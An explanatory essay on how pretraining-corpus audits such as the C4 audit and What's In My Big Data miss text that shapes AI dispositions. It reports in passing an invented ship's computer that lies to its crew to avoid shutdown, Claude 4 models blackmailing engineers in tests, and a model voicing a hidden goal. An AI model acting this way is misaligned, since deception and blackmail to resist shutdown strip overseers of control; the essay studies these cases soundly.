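# Why existing corpus documentation taxonomies miss alignment-relevant content

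## What corpus audits record and what alignment researchers look for

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of writing taken mostly from web pages. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, so researchers audit it by measuring what all of it, or a sample, contains. Most audits cover the origin and cleanliness of the text, along with toxic language and personal data. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, want to know what a model learns from the text about how to behave.

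Two invented documents show how much corpus audits and alignment researchers can differ in what they flag. The first is a story in which a ship's computer tells its crew, politely and with some warmth, that the long-range antenna has failed. In fact the antenna works, but the computer has switched it off so that the crew will never receive the order to shut the computer down. The second is a customer's review of a blender with a leaking lid, and it has a swear word in nearly every sentence. A toxicity detector that works from a list of offensive words flags the review but not the story. An alignment researcher would instead flag the story, because it depicts an AI deceiving the people in charge of it.

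### The parts of an audit

Auditors of a web corpus must first choose which set of documents to examine. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used English corpus, and released three versions of it. The raw English crawl has 1.1 billion documents, the version with every filter except a banned-word list has 395 million, and the finished corpus has 365 million. Auditors can use the finished corpus to describe what a model trained on C4 saw, but they need the larger versions to see what the filters removed.

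The unit of text in C4 is the document, which Dodge and colleagues define as the text scraped from a single URL. The choice of unit matters for stories, because one paragraph may contain a lie that a much later paragraph exposes.

The auditor then needs a labelling scheme, which is a fixed set of categories with rules for assigning text to them, and a detector, which is the procedure that assigns the text. A detector can be a word list, a regular expression (a pattern that matches strings of a certain shape, such as a telephone number) or a trained classifier. Categories and detectors are easy to confuse. For example, the category "toxic" concerns what a text does to people, and a list of swear words is only a rough way to detect it.

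Last, somebody has to read a sample of the detector's matches, because a detector that works well on one kind of text can be close to useless on another. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) used regular expressions to search ten corpora for telephone numbers, then checked random samples of 100 matches by hand. Telephone numbers made up 92 percent of the sampled matches in C4 but only 7 percent in LAION-2B-en, a corpus of image captions.

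Those percentages are the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the category. Recall is the share of items in the category that the detector flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents depict an AI deceiving someone. A detector flags 25 documents, and a reader confirms that 15 of them depict such deception. Precision is then 15/25, or 60 percent, and recall is 15/20, or 75 percent.

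Recall takes much more reading to estimate than precision. To estimate precision, the reader only has to check the 25 flagged documents, but the five missed documents are among 975 unflagged ones. Someone who reads 100 of those at random should expect to find an average of about 0.5 missed documents (100 × 5/975 ≈ 0.5), and will often find none.

Rarity also lowers a detector's precision. Suppose one C4 document in 10,000, or about 36,500 in all, showed an AI deceiving its operators. A detector that caught every one and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the rest would produce about 365,000 false positives, so its precision would be 9 percent.

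### What audits are for

The categories in existing audits reflect the problems their designers wanted to solve. Elazar and colleagues count email addresses and telephone numbers to assess privacy risk, since a model can reproduce personal details from its training text. Audits also check for benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the corpus, which invalidates the test for any model that has already seen them. Dodge and colleagues look for bias by comparing the sentiment of words that appear near the names of ethnic groups. Duplicate documents are another concern because they can make training less efficient and encourage memorisation. The makers of Dolma, another open corpus, used early results from Elazar and colleagues to find bugs in their removal of duplicates. Makers of much smaller datasets had already answered similar questions in two earlier documentation formats,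 datasheets and data statements.

The European Union's AI Act adds legal purposes by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help copyright holders and people whose data a provider has scraped to exercise their rights, and help companies that build on a model to judge the diversity of its data. The notice also mentions scientific research and competition. Providers therefore list their main datasets, give sizes in broad ranges, name the most heavily scraped web domains and describe how they handled copyright and illegal content. One stated aim could cover alignment, since the Commission wants academics to be able to evaluate "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". But the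 notice doesn't require providers to describe how the text portrays AI systems, and readers can't learn this from a list of domain names.

This omission is understandable. A privacy officer looking for telephone numbers has no use for a label that marks fiction about deceitful AI. The 2021 and 2023 audit teams also chose their categories when the idea that writing about AI shapes AI behavior was still a conjecture. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the first controlled study of that idea, came out years later.

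### Dispositions and alignment-relevant text

That study set out to change a model's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in how it acts, such as accepting correction or deceiving its users. Dispositions differ from knowledge, since a model may be able to explain blackmail in detail and never attempt it. They also differ from what a model says it values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping charter and then had them choose ships for trading runs. One version followed the charter in 90 percent of the cases where doing so cost money. Another, for which 2 percent of later training examples favoured profit, followed it in 13 percent. The two versions endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates when asked about it in conversation.

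Baines and colleagues generated their training documents to expose a model to facts, rules or motivations that should influence its later behaviour. People don't write web text for that purpose, so a definition that covers ordinary corpora has to rely on the text's likely effect on a model. Alignment-relevant text is therefore training text that plausibly changes a model's dispositions, regardless of its topic or politeness.

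Alignment-relevant content differs from AI discourse, which is any text about AI systems, including fiction, news, research and conversation. A press release about a chip factory is AI discourse but probably doesn't change a model's dispositions. Text that isn't about AI can change them. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it began to express a wish to harm humans, although the training task was unrelated to any such wish.

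Auditors cannot retrain a model to test each document, so they have to rely on features a reader can see. The two that matter most here are depicted conduct and stance. Depicted conduct is what an agent in a text does, such as lying to its operators or accepting shutdown. Stance is whether the text presents that conduct with approval, with condemnation or neutrally. In the story of the ship's computer, the conduct is deception to avoid shutdown, and the stance depends on whether the lie ends up saving the voyage or killing the crew.

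Alignment researchers pay special attention to AI discourse because of a hypothesis that Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment. A corpus contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to technical papers on how such systems might scheme. When developers later prompt or train a model to speak as an AI assistant, it has to produce what such a character would plausibly do, and it draws on those descriptions. Under this hypothesis, the assistant will tend to act like the AIs in most of the descriptions, whether they deceive and grab power or behave well.

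The mechanism has some support. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modelling the characters in it, including "real and fictional AI systems". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had been trained on no demonstrations. Marks et al. also began a line of reasoning for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips", the stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal.

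Training experiments also provide evidence. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in test scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they suggest that the models' expectations of AIs most likely came from science fiction. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This result does not prove that stories of badly behaved AIs caused the blackmail, nor does it separate the effect of the well-behaved AI stories from that of the other documents. Tice and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they varied AI discourse from the start of pretraining. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent.

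Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested about 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on a model similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Whether the documents showed well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affected results on test questions close to those documents. The effect of the bad examples tended to fade after reasoning training, and average scores on realistic agent tasks did not differ significantly. Similarly, in the charter experiment, a small amount of contrary training undid the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to readers who think people should stop publishing AI takeover scenarios for fear of causing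 a takeover.

These experiments rely largely on synthetic documents in known amounts. To judge how far the results carry over to ordinary training, researchers need to know what ordinary corpora contain and in what proportions. A count of alignment-relevant documents would supply that information, which the experiments mostly lack, but it would not predict how a finished assistant behaves.

### Four ways to miss a document

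A labelling scheme can fail to register the story of the ship's computer for four different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

The most obvious gap is a missing category. Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses, ranging from document length to toxic language, but none covered how texts portray AI. Narrative in general has also been largely overlooked. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) found that narrative qualities are spread unevenly across the sources in Dolma, in ways that current curation practices "neither measure nor account for". A better detector won't help until someone defines the label it should detect.

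A merged category is harder to notice than a missing one, because the document still receives a label. OpenAI reprints two samples from the synthetic training documents. One outlines a film in which an AI monitor in a data centre must choose between deception and truth, and chooses truth. The other is a news feature about an AI monitor that finds a security flaw and keeps silent. Both are polite and discuss AI safety, deception and oversight, so a topic label such as "artificial intelligence" would group them together. An audit using that label would produce identical reports for a corpus made up almost entirely of documents about honest monitors and one made up almost entirely of documents about silent ones. Keywords do not separate the two kinds either, because documents about good conduct often have the AI consider the bad action before rejecting it, as Tice and colleagues note of their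 own. Splitting the category by conduct and by stance would separate them.

Sometimes the scheme has the right category but the detector cannot recognise the case. Dodge and colleagues point out that hateful text can work by innuendo and contain no "bad" word. Deception in a story is even harder to detect. The story can show the ship's computer lying without using the word "lie", and the author may call the machine by a name and never write "AI" or "robot". A reader detects the lie by comparing what the computer tells the crew with the actual state of the antenna, which a word list cannot do. These missed cases lower recall, which a hand check of flagged items does not measure.

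Finally, an earlier filter may have removed the text before the audit began. C4's blocklist filter discarded every document that contained a listed word, some 30 million documents, and Dodge and colleagues found science, medicine and law among them. The filter would also have removed a story in which an AI admits a mistake if any character used a listed word. An audit of the finished corpus correctly leaves out such a story, since no model trained on that corpus saw it. But the audit cannot show whether the filter shifted the balance between good and bad portrayals of AI. That balance may matter a good deal, because in the experiments of Tice and colleagues, adding portrayals of well-behaved AIs improved a model's choices more than filtering out AI discourse did. An auditor needs the discarded text to see the shift, and Dodge and colleagues recommend that corpus makers document what they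 exclude as well as what they keep.

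## The 2021 audit of C4

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting excluded text as one of three levels of description for any corpus built from the web. The other two are the metadata (for instance, which websites the text comes from) and the text itself. They described C4 at all three levels. C4's makers had released scripts for rebuilding the corpus but no copy of it, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars.

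C4 comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. C4's filters drop lines that lack a final punctuation mark or have fewer than three words, then drop pages that have fewer than five sentences, placeholder text, or any word from a list of obscenities. A language detector removes pages it rates less than 99 percent likely to be English. The remaining 365 million documents hold 156 billion tokens, about 11 percent of those in the raw English crawl. Developers used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of the time.

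### Domains, dates and servers

Dodge and colleagues counted tokens by website and found that patents.google.com was the largest source, ahead of Wikipedia and the New York Times. US military sites supplied 33.9 million tokens.

Web pages seldom state reliably when or where they were written, so the team estimated both indirectly. To date the text, they sampled a million URLs and used the day the Internet Archive first indexed each page. By this measure, 92 percent of the text dates from 2011 to 2019, though the archive covers only about 65 percent of C4's URLs and sometimes indexes a page months late. To estimate location, they looked up the servers behind 175,000 URLs and found 51.3 percent of them in the United States. India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations but hosted only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03 percent as many.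 Many sites rent servers abroad, so these figures are only a rough guide to where writers live.

Dates are the most useful of these measurements for alignment because they limit which AI systems a text could describe. C4 predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the corpus can only portray AI through fiction and writing about earlier systems. Domain counts are less useful because one newspaper's website may contain both a review of a film about a murderous computer and a report on a hospital's scheduling software.

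### Test questions in the corpus

Dodge and colleagues measured benchmark contamination by searching C4 for exact copies of test items, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In tests of text generation, between 1.87 and 24.88 percent of the reference answers appeared in the corpus, depending on the test. Rates could also differ within one benchmark. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, had 53.6 percent of its sentences in C4 but only 1.8 percent of its questions.

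This search was easy to specify because the benchmarks contain the exact strings to search for, but an auditor looking for stories in which an AI deceives its crew has no such list.

### How a corpus describes a group and how a model treats it

One analysis in the audit compares how the corpus describes a group with how a model trained on the corpus treats that group, which makes it the closest precedent for a study of dispositions.

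Dodge and colleagues first tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5, on 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities. Each question names two people and gives no information that could settle the answer. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the model has to pick which of them was a bad driver. A paired question asks about something good instead. A group's score is the percentage of questions where the model picks it for a good trait or picks the other group for a bad one, so a model without preferences would give every group about 50 percent. "Jewish" scored 67.1 percent, the highest of the 15, and "Arab" scored 37.0 percent, the second lowest.

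The team then collected the paragraphs in C4 that contain either word and counted the words around it that a sentiment lexicon (a list of words marked as positive or negative) includes. Their measure was the positive share:

positivity = positive words / (positive words + negative words)

Of the 3.4 million sentiment words near "Jewish", 73.2 percent were positive, compared with 65.7 percent of the 1.2 million near "Arab". The corpus therefore associated "Jewish" with positive sentiment more than "Arab", as the model did.

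The match is suggestive but weak. The gap of 7.5 points shrank to 2.0 with another common lexicon and to 1.4 with a short list based on the test questions. The team measured the corpus for only two of the 15 groups, so the corpus and model rankings would match half the time by chance. A word count also doesn't show whom a negative word is about. A paragraph mourning the Arab victims of an air strike counts as negative although it expresses sympathy. This may explain the result for Al Jazeera's articles, where positivity was about 42 percent near "Jewish" and 43 percent near "Arab", presumably because the outlet reports on many wars. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link.

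Later researchers have addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first detect mentions of demographic groups and then classify the text's "regard", meaning its polarity towards the group itself. Regard is a better measure for the mourning paragraph.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested the link between corpus and model on many word pairs instead of two groups. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as a sentence that calls Italy full of lazy people and a twin that says "diligent". For each pair they measured how closely the model's own training corpus associates each description with the group. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how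 often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The model tends to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the stereotyped word is more closely associated with the group in the corpus. In two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, this correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently significant from step 2,000. It largely persisted through post-training in OLMo 2, the only one of the two with post-training stages to check.

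This is better evidence than the 2021 comparison, but it is still a correlation, and changing the corpus had mixed effects. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different data mixtures and found broadly similar bias profiles. In models trained without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions.

### If the group were AI systems

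An auditor could repeat the 2021 analysis with AI systems as the group, by counting sentiment words near terms such as "robot" and then testing whether a model favours AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) have already tested models in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, where they had 11 models estimate salaries from real job records. Swapping a job's title for a matched AI-related one, and changing nothing else, raised the estimates by about 10 percent. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7 percent more than their matches. The researchers did not measure any training corpus, so their results cannot show where the preference comes from.

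Even a complete version of this study would only show how a model treats AI as a topic. Alignment researchers mostly want to know how a model acts when it is the AI, and the comparison with ethnic groups does not hold there. UnifiedQA answered questions about Arab and Jewish women without being told that it was either. Developers do tell a model that it is an AI assistant, both in post-training and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

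Such an identity can reverse a model's answers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match the names of AI systems with good and bad words. Through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o had no information about which model it was, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 53 percent of answers, which is close to chance. The figure rose to 94 percent when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 percent when they told it that it was Gemini. The model's training text was the same each time, so no count of sentiment near the two names could have predicted the reversal.

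The effect is smaller on tasks with a correct answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a question together with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of trials when nobody had a label, and in 17.4 percent when the researchers described both the model and the other participants as AI assistants. Describing the other participants as human had no significant effect. A meaningless shared label, "Group Blue", raised the rate to 16.4 percent. Much of the effect may therefore come from sharing any label, regardless of what the corpus contains about AI.

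Post-training also supplies much of the role. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched the training data of two small open model families for the stock formula chatbots use to deny being conscious. It was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the post-training example dialogues. An audit of pretraining text therefore mostly measures descriptions of AIs as third parties. How far a model applies these descriptions to itself depends on a role it receives later.

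Sentiment is also the wrong measure for alignment-relevant content. A hostile description of an ethnic group is already a harm, but a description of an AI system matters because of the behaviour a model might copy from it. A novel that condemns a lying computer surrounds it with negative words, and an advertisement for a "brilliant" trading bot surrounds the bot with positive ones. Counting these words doesn't show whether either machine lied or accepted correction.

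The 2021 audit also did not change the descriptions and retrain the model to measure the effect. Tice and colleagues did this for descriptions of AI systems, and their results suggest that negative descriptions do limited damage. They added synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the training tokens, and then had the model choose between two actions as an AI assistant. Misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent on questions the documents covered and stayed at 40 percent on other questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate on both sets of questions.

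### What the bad-word list deleted

C4's makers used a list of obscenities originally compiled to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocompletions. The list includes the word "sex".

Dodge and colleagues examined the deletions in three ways. They first sorted 100,000 randomly chosen deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with religion, gaming and infant care.

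They then used 22 regular expressions to find mentions of identity groups, and calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentions of each group and deletion. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with deletion. They read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mention "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" documents to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

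Finally, they estimated the dialect of each document with an existing statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The filter deleted 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8 percent of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07 percent were in African American English. A model built from tweets may misclassify many web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

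Judging by the sizes of the three C4 versions, the blocklist also tended to remove longer documents. The 30 million documents it removed held 42 billion tokens, or roughly 1,400 each, while those that survived average about 430. This is expected, since a single match is enough to remove a document and a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. A full-length story about an AI is therefore at greater risk of removal than a short product notice about one.

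Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. A filter's purpose is a poor guide to its effects, so auditors have to read what it deletes. They also have to repeat the check for each corpus. Yahia and colleagues studied models whose makers had used the same quality classifier to keep the top 10 percent of documents. On one benchmark, this filtering raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. A blocklist of AI terms, such as the one Tice and colleagues used, needs the same checks.

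### Machine-generated text before and after ChatGPT

In the 2021 audit of C4, "machine-generated text" referred mainly to patents. Google machine-translates foreign patents into English, and more than 10 percent of the patents that C4 took from Google Patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. At most this share was translated, because many of these offices also accept an English version. Some older patents had also gone through text-recognition software, which misspells some words and skips others. The category therefore identified text of doubtful quality. Dodge and colleagues expected machine-generated text to become more common.

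The amount of machine-generated text on the web has grown since the audit, and most of it now comes from language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that a language model had written or edited text on about 24 percent of pages in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8 percent among English-only pages, and it was much higher on .com sites (29.5 percent) than on .edu sites (6.1 percent). The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

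These figures depend heavily on the detector. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of human text in benchmark tests. They then ran it on pages crawled before 2022, where nearly every flag had to be an error, and it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. Their estimates correct for these false alarms and for AI text the detectors miss.

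Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Using the same open detector on English pages, it found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of pages from July 2026, without correcting for errors. Missed text probably explains only part of the difference. If Pew's detector caught 72.5 percent of AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate from English benchmarks, the correction would raise 10 percent to about 14. But Pew also used a stricter cut-off, which flagged only around 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT and probably missed more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. The safest estimate seems to be that between a tenth and a third of English pages now contain AI-written text.

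For alignment, the change in the kind of machine-generated text matters as much as the growth in its amount. A page of plumbing advice written by a chatbot shows how an AI assistant answers, hedges or refuses, while a machine-translated patent does not. A single "machine-generated" label covers both pages but leaves out a human-written story about a ship's computer, which also depicts AI behavior. Auditors therefore need to record who wrote a text separately from how any AI in it behaves. Current detectors are poorly suited to some of the most relevant cases. Visokay and colleagues score each page as a whole, so they may miss a short chatbot transcript inside a journalist's article.

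## What's In My Big Data: counting and searching ten corpora

A developer can't tell from an audit of a single corpus whether another corpus would have been a better choice. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran the same sixteen analyses on ten English corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. These include C4, larger web crawls (mC4-en and OSCAR), mixed collections (The Pile and RedPajama), academic papers (S2ORC and peS2o), image captions (LAION-2B-en) and source code (The Stack). The team also released its toolkit, WIMBD, so that other auditors could reuse the code and add their own analyses.

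### Two operations and sixteen analyses

The toolkit counts by map-reduce, a standard way of dividing a large job among many processors. For example, to count the documents in C4 that contain the word "robot", each processor counts the matching documents in some of the corpus's 1,024 files (the "map" step), and the program then adds up the subtotals (the "reduce" step). This works for anything a program can compute from one document at a time, such as its length or the number of email addresses.

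A big corpus contains billions of different ten-word sequences, too many to keep a separate tally for each in memory. The program instead turns each sequence into a number by a fixed rule, called a hash function, and keeps one tally per number. Two sequences sometimes share a number, so the reported count of a common sequence can be too high, but never too low.

The second operation, search, uses Elasticsearch, which is built on an inverted index. Like the index of a book, an inverted index lists the documents that contain each word. To find documents with both "robot" and "shutdown", the engine compares two lists instead of rereading the corpus. Elazar and colleagues searched four of the corpora for the test questions of 82 benchmarks. For 15 of the benchmarks, at least 5 percent of the questions appeared in one corpus or another, and RedPajama contained every question from COPA, a test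 of causal reasoning.

The sixteen analyses fall into four groups.

| Group | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Data statistics | corpus size; web domains; http or https; domain suffixes such as .com; dates; server locations; languages |
| Data quality | most and least common word sequences; duplicates; document lengths |
| Community and society | benchmark contamination; personal data; toxic language; sentiment around demographic terms |
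| Comparison across corpora | similarity of vocabulary; shared documents |

Most of the findings in What's In My Big Data aren't about what the documents say, but some would affect any count of AI portrayals. About half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, and one login notice occurs 1.8 million times in OSCAR. An auditor counting stories about AI must decide whether to include copies. A model trains on every copy left in the corpus, but a few heavily copied pages could dominate the total. The corpora also overlap. Half of RedPajama's distinct documents come from C4, so they had already passed C4's banned-word filter.

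Only three of the analyses examine the content of the texts: those of personal data, toxic language and demographic sentiment.

### Personal data

Elazar and colleagues search for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network), with one regular expression for each. The expression for telephone numbers matches ten digits in groups of three, three and four. Further rules discard likely errors, such as a match within 50 characters of "ISBN", where the digits probably identify a book.

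The team multiplied each raw count by the precision it measured in hand checks. In C4, this reduced 21.4 million matches for telephone numbers to an estimated 19.7 million real ones. The correction was much larger for The Stack, which had 505 million matches. Only 9 percent of the sampled matches there were telephone numbers, since source code is full of long digit strings. IP addresses have the same format as many software version numbers, and the precision of IP address matches never rose above 56 percent.

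Some of these estimates are based on very few checked matches. The reported precision for telephone numbers in S2ORC is 100 percent, but the sample contained only one match, so the resulting estimate of 1.5 million is close to a guess.

The per-token figures also seem to contain a mistake. Elazar and colleagues report about 7 telephone numbers per million tokens in C4, but their own totals (19.7 million numbers in 153.6 billion tokens) give about 128. The published rates for C4, mC4-en and OSCAR match each corpus's count divided by the token total of another of the three. With the right totals, mC4-en still has the most telephone numbers per token, but OSCAR overtakes it on email addresses.

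Elazar and colleagues did not measure recall, which they say is hard to estimate for this task. The ten-digit pattern probably misses many phone numbers written in the formats of other countries. They chose three types of personal information that have a standard format, and they point out that much personal information has none, so no regular expression can find it.

### Toxic language

The toolkit measures toxicity with a lexicon and a classifier. The lexicon, by Zhou and colleagues, sorts terms into three categories: possibly offensive mentions of minority identities, other possibly offensive terms, and harmless mentions of minority identities. The classifier was trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. It labels each sentence separately, and a document counts as toxic if any of its sentences is labeled toxic.

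| Corpus | Toxic documents, classifier (%) | Toxic documents, lexicon (%) | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 5.75 | 0.01 | 227 |
| OpenWebText | 16.47 | 13.8 | 634 |
| OSCAR | 9.58 | 8.97 | 423 |
| S2ORC | 10.52 | 16.55 | 4,538 |
| peS2o | 9.56 | 17.0 | 4,582 |
| LAION-2B-en | 1.09 | 0.89 | 10 |

The two methods' results differ most on C4. The lexicon flags almost nothing because C4's makers had already deleted every document containing a word from a similar list. The classifier flags 5.75 percent of documents, or about 21 million. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be catching subtler toxicity that word lists miss. That is plausible, but some of those documents could be false positives. The team reports no manual check of either toxicity detector, although it did one for personal data.

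The lexicon's highest per-document rates are in the two corpora of academic papers. Elazar and colleagues call the peS2o result surprising and don't explain it. Length probably accounts for much of it, as with C4's blocklist, since the median paper in peS2o is about 20 times as long as the median page in C4. Per token, possibly offensive terms are only about a quarter as common in peS2o as in OSCAR (136 against 514 per million). Image captions have the highest rate per token of all ten corpora, at 946 per million, but few are flagged because most are only about ten tokens long.

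The same problem affects any detector that flags a document on the strength of one sentence. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of *n* sentences is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one flagged sentence is enough to flag a document, a sentence-level error rate of 0.1 percent gives a page of 10 sentences about a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, and a paper of 200 sentences about an 18 percent chance. A sentence-level detector of deceitful AIs would likewise flag too many novels, including ones whose AIs are honest.

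### Sentiment around demographic terms

The last of the three analyses comes closest to measuring how a text portrays someone. Its word list covers gender (male and female pronouns), religion (the names of several major religions) and race (combinations such as "black woman"). The program splits each document into sentences, gives each sentence a sentiment score, and averages the scores of all the sentences that contain a given term:

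average for a term = sum of the scores of sentences containing it / number of such sentences

This differs from the 2021 audit of C4, which counted positive and negative words near the names of two ethnic groups.

Most terms had neutral or slightly positive averages, with little difference between corpora. The exception was "black", which scored lower than the other terms in every corpus tested. Elazar and colleagues present the analysis as a way to detect bias in the corpora, but at least part of this result may come from the scoring tool.

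That tool is TextBlob, a free text-analysis library. It gives a sentence a polarity between −1 and 1, according to its *API Reference*. Moro, in *Counting Feeling*, found that the library's main method looks up each word in a list of 2,918 words with fixed scores and averages the scores it finds. The list's makers assigned those scores by hand or inferred them from related words. A sentence with no listed words scores 0.0, the same as one whose positive and negative words cancel out.

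*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis* (2024) reports that TextBlob scores "You're white" at 0 and "You're black" at −0.1666. Every sentence the toolkit matches for "black" contains the word, so each score includes this penalty regardless of the rest of the sentence. A fixed penalty in TextBlob would also explain why the result hardly varied between corpora as different as image captions and academic papers.

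### Running the same code on AI terms

An auditor could replace the demographic terms with words such as "robot", "chatbot" and "artificial intelligence" and rerun the analysis. This would take very little programming because the terms sit in a single file. Elazar and colleagues report that the demographic analysis of C4 took 11.7 hours on a rented machine with 224 processors and cost about $110. All the analyses together cost $443, excluding hosting for the search engine. At the same rate, the demographic analysis would cost about $1,900 on mC4-en, which has nearly 18 times as many tokens. The team used 10 percent samples for some corpora.

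The swap needs care because the WIMBD code matches different kinds of term in different ways. It compares religious terms with whole words, allowing for a plural "s". Single words such as "robot" belong in that list, in both capitalised and lower-case forms. A phrase such as "artificial intelligence" cannot match a single word, so it has to go in the list of racial terms, which the code matches as character strings anywhere in a sentence. "AI" should not go in that list because it would also match "AIDS" and "MAIL". The original analysis has the same weakness, since a search for "white man" also matches "white mansion". The code then records each phrase under its first word, which would merge "artificial intelligence" with "artificial neural network".

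The code skips every document longer than 99,999 characters, and most novels are several times that length. This hardly matters for C4, where the median page has 1,153 characters, but in The Pile, which includes a large collection of books, it would exclude many of the longest portrayals of AI.

For each term, the run would produce a count of the sentences that mention it and their average sentiment. The count is useful because it would show how often a corpus mentions AI systems, and an auditor who wanted only the count could get it far more cheaply by skipping the sentiment step. For comparison, the search for personal data in C4 took 25 minutes and cost about $4.

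The average is much less informative. TextBlob takes its scores from *en-sentiment.xml*, a word list in which De Smedt and Daelemans define "artificial" in the sense of "artificially formal" and score it at −0.6. The list has no entry for "AI", so a sentence that spells out "artificial intelligence" tends to score lower than the same sentence with the abbreviation. A corpus of formal reports could look more hostile to AI than a corpus of blog posts only because the reports use the abbreviation less often.

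A sentence can also mention AI without being about it. TextBlob's demonstration text is a review of a film about a flesh-eating blob. One sentence compares the monster to a scenario from theorists "fearful of artificial intelligence run rampant", and has a sentiment score of −0.341. The extended analysis would add this score to the total for artificial intelligence, although the sentence describes the monster.

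### Sentiment and depicted conduct

A better word list would remove some of these errors, but the average would still not measure conduct. The invented sentences below show why. Their scores follow from the word list, assuming it has no entry for the other words.

| Sentence | Scored word | Score | What the AI does | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The autonomous robot deceived its crew. | autonomous (+0.4) | +0.4 | deceives | neutral |
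| The artificial intelligence obeyed its crew. | artificial (−0.6) | −0.6 | obeys | neutral |
| The robot lied to its crew about the awful weather. | awful (−1.0) | −1.0 | deceives | neutral |
| The robot's lie to its crew was awful. | awful (−1.0) | −1.0 | deceives | condemns |

The first sentence, about a deceitful robot, scores one point higher than the second, about an obedient AI, because the adjectives determine both scores. The last two sentences have the same score, even though one is negative about the lie and the other about the weather.

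The scores also don't reflect who does what to whom. Moro found that TextBlob gives "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" the same score, −0.15. By the same logic, a sentence about a robot deceiving an engineer would score the same as one about an engineer deceiving a robot. The difference matters for alignment because only the first gives a model an example of an AI deceiving someone.

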